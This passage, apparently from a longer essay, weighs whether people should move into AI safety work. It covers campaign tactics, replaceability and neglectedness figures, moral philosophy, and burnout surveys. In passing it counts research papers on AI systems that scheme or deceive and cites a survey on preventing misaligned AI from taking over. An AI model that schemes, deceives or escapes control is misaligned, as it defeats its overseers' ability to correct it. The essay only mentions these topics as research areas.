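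If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, bills on it could very soon become harder to pass. Hashim expects Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes, so even with 56 seats they would need four Republican votes, and President Trump would still have to sign the result. Public First's poor results with Republicans add to the difficulty. Conservative volunteers may therefore be especially valuable, because Republican senators have more reason to listen to people who might vote for them.

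Campaigners can also lose credibility by exaggerating. If a volunteer tells a legislator that AI will kill everyone by 2028 and it doesn't, the legislator will have little reason to listen to them in 2029. The volunteer can avoid this by explaining that experts disagree and that some expect disaster within a few years. Borrowing popular arguments is a subtler temptation. Someone worried mainly about superintelligence might find it easier to oppose a data centre by talking about its water use, but neighbours who discover this will trust them less next time.

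Violence would probably do the most damage. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that peaceful Black-led protests in the 1960s increased support for Democrats in nearby areas, while violent ones moved between 1.5% and 8% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after a reported threat from someone previously involved with Stop AI. Stop AI says it is committed to non-violence, but many people who saw the news would not have distinguished one group of AI protesters from another.

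Campaigners also disagree about what to ask for. Some want companies to stop developing more powerful AI, while others want the most careful companies to stay ahead. Hashim and colleagues quote Geoffrey Irving, who wants Anthropic or OpenAI to stop now, even if no other company does. Public First relies on supporters at Anthropic. A PauseAI volunteer and a Public First donor might both say they work for AI safety, yet lobby the same senator on opposite sides of a compromise bill.

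Groups with bigger demands don't necessarily harm moderate ones. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022) that people sometimes like moderate activists more when they can compare them with radical ones. But in their experiments, radical tactics produced this effect and a radical agenda did not, so asking for a complete halt may not make a testing requirement look more reasonable. Volunteers should find out which of these aims a group has before joining, since the label "AI safety" covers both.

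## Does it follow that most people should make AI risk their own priority?

Even if society should do far more about AI risk, only a small share of people would have to work on it full-time. Suppose 3,000 people now work on AI safety and the right number is a hundred times larger. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so the field would need roughly one in 12,000 of them. The rest could accept the whole case for AI safety and stay in their jobs.

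Nobody has decided who should fill the 300,000 places, so each person still has to work out whether they would do more good in one of them than where they are now.

### What one person's move adds

Ana runs operations at a hospital, and an AI safety organisation offers her a similar job. She would do 100 units of good there, and the runner-up, Ben, would do 80. If Ana accepts, Ben will work somewhere else and do 30 units.

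If Ana takes the job, she does 100 units of good and Ben does 30 elsewhere, for a total of 130. If she declines, Ben does 80 in the job, and Ana does whatever good she would have done at the hospital. Her move is therefore worth 50 units minus the value of her hospital work. This 50 is more than the 20-unit difference between Ana and Ben in the job because it includes the 30 units Ben does elsewhere. The hospital can replace Ana too, so the amount to subtract is only the difference her leaving makes there.

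If that difference is 10 units, she should move. If it is 90, perhaps because she is the only person keeping a small rural hospital open, her move does 40 units of harm. She is better than Ben at the AI job, but the world is better off if he takes it. Economists would say Ben has a comparative advantage in the AI job because he gives up much less to do it.

People who consult only a ranking of causes overlook whether the work suits them. Alex Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that some readers see technical AI safety research at the top of its list of careers and conclude that they have to do it, even if it suits them badly.

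The value of Ana's move also depends on what happens to Ben:

| The job | Good Ben would do in it | Good Ben does elsewhere | Value of Ana's move, before subtracting her hospital work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is good enough, so it stays empty | None | No change | 100 |
| Ben is a good runner-up | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Ben is almost as good and leaves the field | 98 | 10 | 12 |
| Ben is almost as good and gets a similar post | 98 | 90 | 92 |

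The last two rows describe equally crowded hiring rounds. Ana pushes Ben out of the field if it has more good candidates than posts, but if it has more posts than good candidates, he goes to the next employer, who needed him. She therefore can't tell whether she is needed just because a job gets hundreds of applications. A chief operating officer with the right experience is probably in the first row or the last, and a recent graduate applying for a junior programme job is probably in the third.

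80,000 Hours, which made this reasoning popular, has since played it down. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that employers often leave a skilled post empty when their chosen candidate turns it down. 80,000 Hours also admits that its early account was misleadingly simple. Some people had concluded from that account that they should avoid useful jobs altogether and earn money to donate.

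80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) points out that the gap between the best applicant and the second-best depends on how ability varies. If the good that applicants would do follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 10 applicants beats the second-best by about 8 units on average, the best of 100 by about 5, and the best of 1,000 by about 4. In some kinds of work, though, a few people achieve many times as much as everyone else. On one common model of this (a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3), the best applicant is expected to do 1.5 times as much good as the second-best, whether 10 people apply or 1,000.

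Employers in effective altruism have suggested in surveys that hiring their second choice instead of their first would lose about a third of a post's value. A sceptic pointed out that such an employer should be equally happy with the first choice working two-thirds of the hours for a full salary. That is believable for a director but much less so for a junior event organiser. Employers also can't always tell who the best applicant is, and they gain little from differences between applicants that they can't detect.

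### Is the field still neglected?

The case for moving into AI safety work also depends on few people doing it, which is less true than it was. Estimates of the field's size rose from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. If each doubling of the field does the same amount of good, a newcomer in 2025 did about 36% as much good as one in 2022 (400 ÷ 1,100).

But AI development has also grown over the same years, so there is probably more safety work worth doing. Money, applicants and experienced staff are worth considering separately.

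Funding for AI safety has grown faster than the largest technology companies' capital spending, but from a much lower level. Safety funding probably more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft raised their capital spending from roughly $250 billion in 2024 to roughly $400 billion in 2025. In 2025 these companies spent about $700 on data centres and other equipment for every dollar that the main safety funders gave. Not all of that equipment is for AI, and the companies also pay for some safety work themselves, but neither correction comes close to closing the gap.

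The number of applicants has also grown. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently has accepted 4% to 7%. The number of papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences grew about 29% a year, from 2,701 in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025. Interest in safety careers has almost certainly grown faster.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* finds that technical staff at safety organisations grew by about 21% a year. The computing power used to train leading models grew much faster, by four to five times a year, as the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024. Experienced staff are even scarcer. Anyone with ten years of full-time work in AI safety must have started by 2016, when the field had very few jobs. MATS found that organisations without enough supervisors hire only people who need almost no supervision, which keeps out juniors who could later have become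 supervisors. Managers from other industries can ease this shortage much faster than new graduates can.

According to an older argument, all these figures leave out most of the people doing relevant work. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that specialised safety groups are small even beside a single academic subfield, and that ordinary academic research overlaps with theirs. A newer count, which used an AI model to classify every paper accepted at the three conferences, supports this. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, roughly doubling every year. Only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder.

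One reply to the older argument was that almost any cause looks less neglected if we count everyone whose work touches on it, and that much of the academic work would matter little for very powerful AI. The newer count gives some support to that reply too. Of its 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpreting what happens inside models, but only 34 were about AI systems that scheme or deceive, and 9 were about keeping control of systems that might be misaligned.

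Leaders in the field also think the effort is unevenly spread. In a February 2026 survey, 59 people at a private meeting on existential risk most wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and slightly favoured less work on preventing misaligned AI from taking over. Advocacy and policy ranked well above technical research, which only 15% put among their top three priorities. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of views and had circulated essays promoting some of them. The survey is still good evidence that an influential group no longer considers technical alignment the most neglected part of the problem.

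So a young researcher entering a popular area now joins a fairly crowded field, while an experienced director or political organiser doesn't.

### Does AI make other causes pointless?

Another reason some people put AI first is that they think it will soon make work on poverty, animal welfare or nuclear war useless. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, a non-profit that studies several of these causes, have answered three versions of this argument.

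The first argument is that a well-behaved superintelligence will solve our other problems for us. Rethink Priorities replies that many problems persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Scientists have developed excellent HIV drugs, but the United States has cut the aid programmes that deliver them, and by one estimate such cuts will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Some problems, unlike malaria, benefit industries that will also have AI. Meat companies, for example, will use it to make factory farming more profitable. Aid can also help people before superintelligence arrives. A mosquito net lasts about three years, as one reader noted, so a net bought today will have served its full life even if superintelligence arrives in five.

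Rethink Priorities was less convincing when it predicted that factories for cultured meat would take years to build. A reader thought a couple of years might be enough if AI had designed an efficient process and made investors rich. One of the researchers agreed that construction probably wouldn't be the main obstacle, and said the harder question was whether people would eat the meat.

In the second version of the argument, misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters. The same could be said of nuclear war, yet hardly anyone thinks we should all abandon all other work to prevent it. If there is a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity before a project produces its benefits, the project keeps 90% of its expected value. Some work becomes more valuable, because AI could also leave everyone alive but under a permanent dictatorship, or with far more factory farms.

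The third version of the argument is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that other causes should save their money and wait. Rethink Priorities points out that a cause that stops work for several years loses its experts. If AI is as likely to help a project as to hinder it, the present plan is still the best guess. The argument also counts against work on AI, since today's safety research and laws may not suit the systems of 2035. Confident predictions of upheaval can also be wrong. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government.

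Defenders of putting AI first say this answers the wrong claim. AI work can be more important than malaria work even if malaria work is still useful, and Rethink Priorities says it didn't try to compare the two. Another reader proposed the more moderate claim that AI lowers the value of other causes by 50% to 90%. If a farm-animal project keeps 30% of its value, the value of AI work relative to that project more than triples. One of the researchers replied that AI can also raise a project's value. For example, controlling the ingredients of biological weapons becomes more important if AI makes it easy to learn how to use them.

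The defenders are right that the comparison is still open. But the answer depends on how much one more person lowers the risk from AI, and nobody has measured that. Until someone does, a malaria worker has no reason to think their job is futile, and only an uncertain reason to think a job in AI safety would be better.

Critics also complain that AI has already drawn effort away from poverty and animal welfare. One describes former effective altruists who now call themselves AI safety people and have stopped asking which problem matters most. This critic recommends that they regularly compare their projects with factory farming or with mothers burying their children, because speculative arguments often look weaker beside suffering that is certain. Another critic, a long-standing effective altruist, says the movement's conferences, careers advice and grants are less and less relevant to the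 critic's own work.

The evidence that AI is drawing people and money away from other causes is mixed. 80,000 Hours certainly moved its effort to AI. But one reader of the Rethink Priorities analysis believed that funding for poverty and animal welfare had held steady, while funding for nuclear war and other catastrophes had fallen dramatically. Nobody seems to have counted the people working on each cause. If a cause has lost a third of its staff, the same assumption about doublings implies that a newcomer there now does 50% more good, which is a reason for some people to work on that cause instead of AI.

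The philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, proposes a compromise in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). He wants the movement to prepare for a world with AGI, but to work on much more than traditional AI safety, such as the welfare of AI systems, their ability to persuade people and the concentration of power. That would use a wider range of skills, though it would offer little to someone whose expertise is in malaria.

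### What morality can demand

Even if Ana would do more good by moving, she may not have a duty to move. Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) makes the best-known case for such a duty. Singer argues that if we walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, we ought to wade in, even if it ruins our clothes. His general principle is that we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. The principle applies no matter how far away the victims are, or how many other people could help and don't.

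On the most generous estimate in the worked example, an AI safety worker saves 8,000 lives in expectation. It is hard to argue that a salary or a house is of comparable importance. But the principle also applies to other causes. A large donation to a malaria charity prevents something very bad too, and the evidence for it is much better. Singer himself warned in 2021 that viewing today's problems through the lens of human extinction can make them seem almost unimportant.

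Bernard Williams attacked this way of thinking in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagines George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams doubts this is right, because it treats George's deepest convictions as one more item to add up and asks him to set aside the commitments his life is built on.

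An event manager is in nearly the same position if she thinks an AI company is reckless and a friend tells her that somebody keener will take the job there if she doesn't. Williams's point also supports people who stay out of AI safety. A children's nurse may have built her life around her work, and she doesn't owe it to anyone to treat that commitment as a preference that a better estimate could outweigh. Still, people can use commitments as comfortable excuses, and Williams gives no rule for telling a real commitment from an excuse.

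Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982) asks whether we should want to be as good as possible. A person who spent every hour helping others would have no time to read novels, play the oboe or improve their tennis. Wolf thinks such a life would be strangely barren, and that we can reasonably want other things for ourselves and the people we love. Her argument supports making time for these interests, but it doesn't show that someone who does so can ignore a child drowning in a pond.

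Duties to particular people also limit how far someone should prioritize AI risk. A mother with dementia may need her own son, and nobody else can take his place. Suppose a father moves abroad for an AI safety job, where his work lowers everyone's risk of dying by one in a million. His daughter gets that small benefit but is certain to lose his company. The only doctor in a village or a teacher halfway through the school year can have similar duties to a community, though these usually end once a replacement arrives.

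Samuel Scheffler suggested a middle way in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), which lets each person give their own interests more weight than other people's, up to a limit. If someone could give their own interests 1,000 times as much weight, and a career change would be as bad for them as losing a tenth of a life, they could refuse any job that saves fewer than 100 lives. In the worked example, that would excuse them if the job saved 24 or 80 lives, but not if it saved 800 or 8,000. Whether a limit of this kind excuses someone therefore still depends on which estimate is right. It seems unreasonable to call someone selfish for keeping their job when nobody can say which one is.

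### Anxiety and burnout

Psychological strain is one of the downsides of a career in AI safety. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar problems, and discussed the results with 80,000 Hours in June 2026. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45.

| Problem | Share reporting it |
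|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

Just over half said such problems did at least moderate damage to their work. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression. The most common complaint was long-lasting strain in people who were still doing their jobs.

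These people chose to answer a survey about psychological difficulties, which probably raises the figures, and not all of them work on AI. The survey also can't show that thinking about extinction causes their unhappiness. In a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. AI safety has some of the same ordinary causes of stress, including short contracts, repeated applications and competition for status. If those are causing the unhappiness, steadier jobs and better managers would help more than talking about extinction.

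Some accounts do point to the subject itself. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), by a participant in the Generator Residency, the programme for generalists in Berkeley, describes a resident who arrived ready to make a major life change, burned out quickly and went back towards a conventional career. The resident worked and ate with AI safety people and heard the same conversations at home. A senior programme manager suggested that people burn out even without very long hours, because there is always another moral reason to keep going.

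People outside AI safety can find it hard to support those in it. A coach writes in *Knowing too much alone* that clients may spend most of a therapy session explaining AI before they get to how they feel. The coach admits to a professional interest in the problem and knows of no study of it in AI safety.

A career change that goes badly can do harm that lasts after the person leaves the new job. One person left work with children for a career meant to do more good, was unproductive and unhappy for years, and then found they could no longer do their old job as well. This is one story, and the new career may not have been in AI, but it shows why it can be a mistake to count on going back.

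The field-builder who described the Berkeley resident thinks people who encourage such moves have some responsibility for what happens afterwards. A recruiter could start by asking what a candidate's partner thinks of the plan.

### "Jog, don't sprint"

Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is convinced that AI could make this the most important century in history, but he advises against rushing into a job that is a mediocre fit. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, published on Cold Takes, he says he would rather people stayed out of AI, built up their skills and waited for a job that is a great fit. He also warns against treating this as a time to be a hero. He advises finding a good job and working about as hard as one would at any other, because people who go all in tend to lose their open-mindedness, mental health and judgement.

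He suggests that people who aren't ready to move talk to friends about the risks, learn how AI systems work, and save enough money to change jobs if the right one comes up. A few might be able to join the board of an AI company or another important organisation.

Karnofsky is calm, but he doesn't think the danger is small. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reports that Karnofsky later put the chance of things going well at about 50% if the world stays reckless. Karnofsky has also argued against what 80,000 Hours calls "hardcore utilitarianism". He now works in the AI industry himself, at Anthropic, where his wife is president.

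People who expect AGI very soon find this too slow. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, Todd thinks AI could take over AI research within a few years. If it does, someone who waits three years for the perfect job might miss the period that mattered.

Suppose Ana could start a mediocre job now and do 40 units of good a year, or wait two years for one where she would do 100. Over T years the first choice gives 40 × T and the second gives 100 × (T − 2), so waiting is better if the work will matter for more than about three years and four months. If there is only a 50% chance that the better job turns up, and she would otherwise take the mediocre one after two years, that threshold rises to four years and eight months. Counting the good she does at the hospital while she waits would strengthen the case for waiting, and counting the chance that a mediocre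 job leads to a better one would weaken it.

The same reasoning applies to working hours. Someone who works 60 hours a week and burns out after 18 months has worked about 4,500 hours. Someone who works 40 hours a week reaches that total after two years and three months and can keep going. The 60-hour week is better only if the work stops mattering before that point and the sixtieth hour of the week is as useful as the tenth.

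Very short timelines therefore justify more haste, but mostly for people who already have a suitable offer, and Karnofsky wouldn't tell them to wait. The two views conflict over people who haven't yet found a good fit. For them, urgency is a reason to spend this month finding out whether a suitable job exists, which they can do without quitting their current one.
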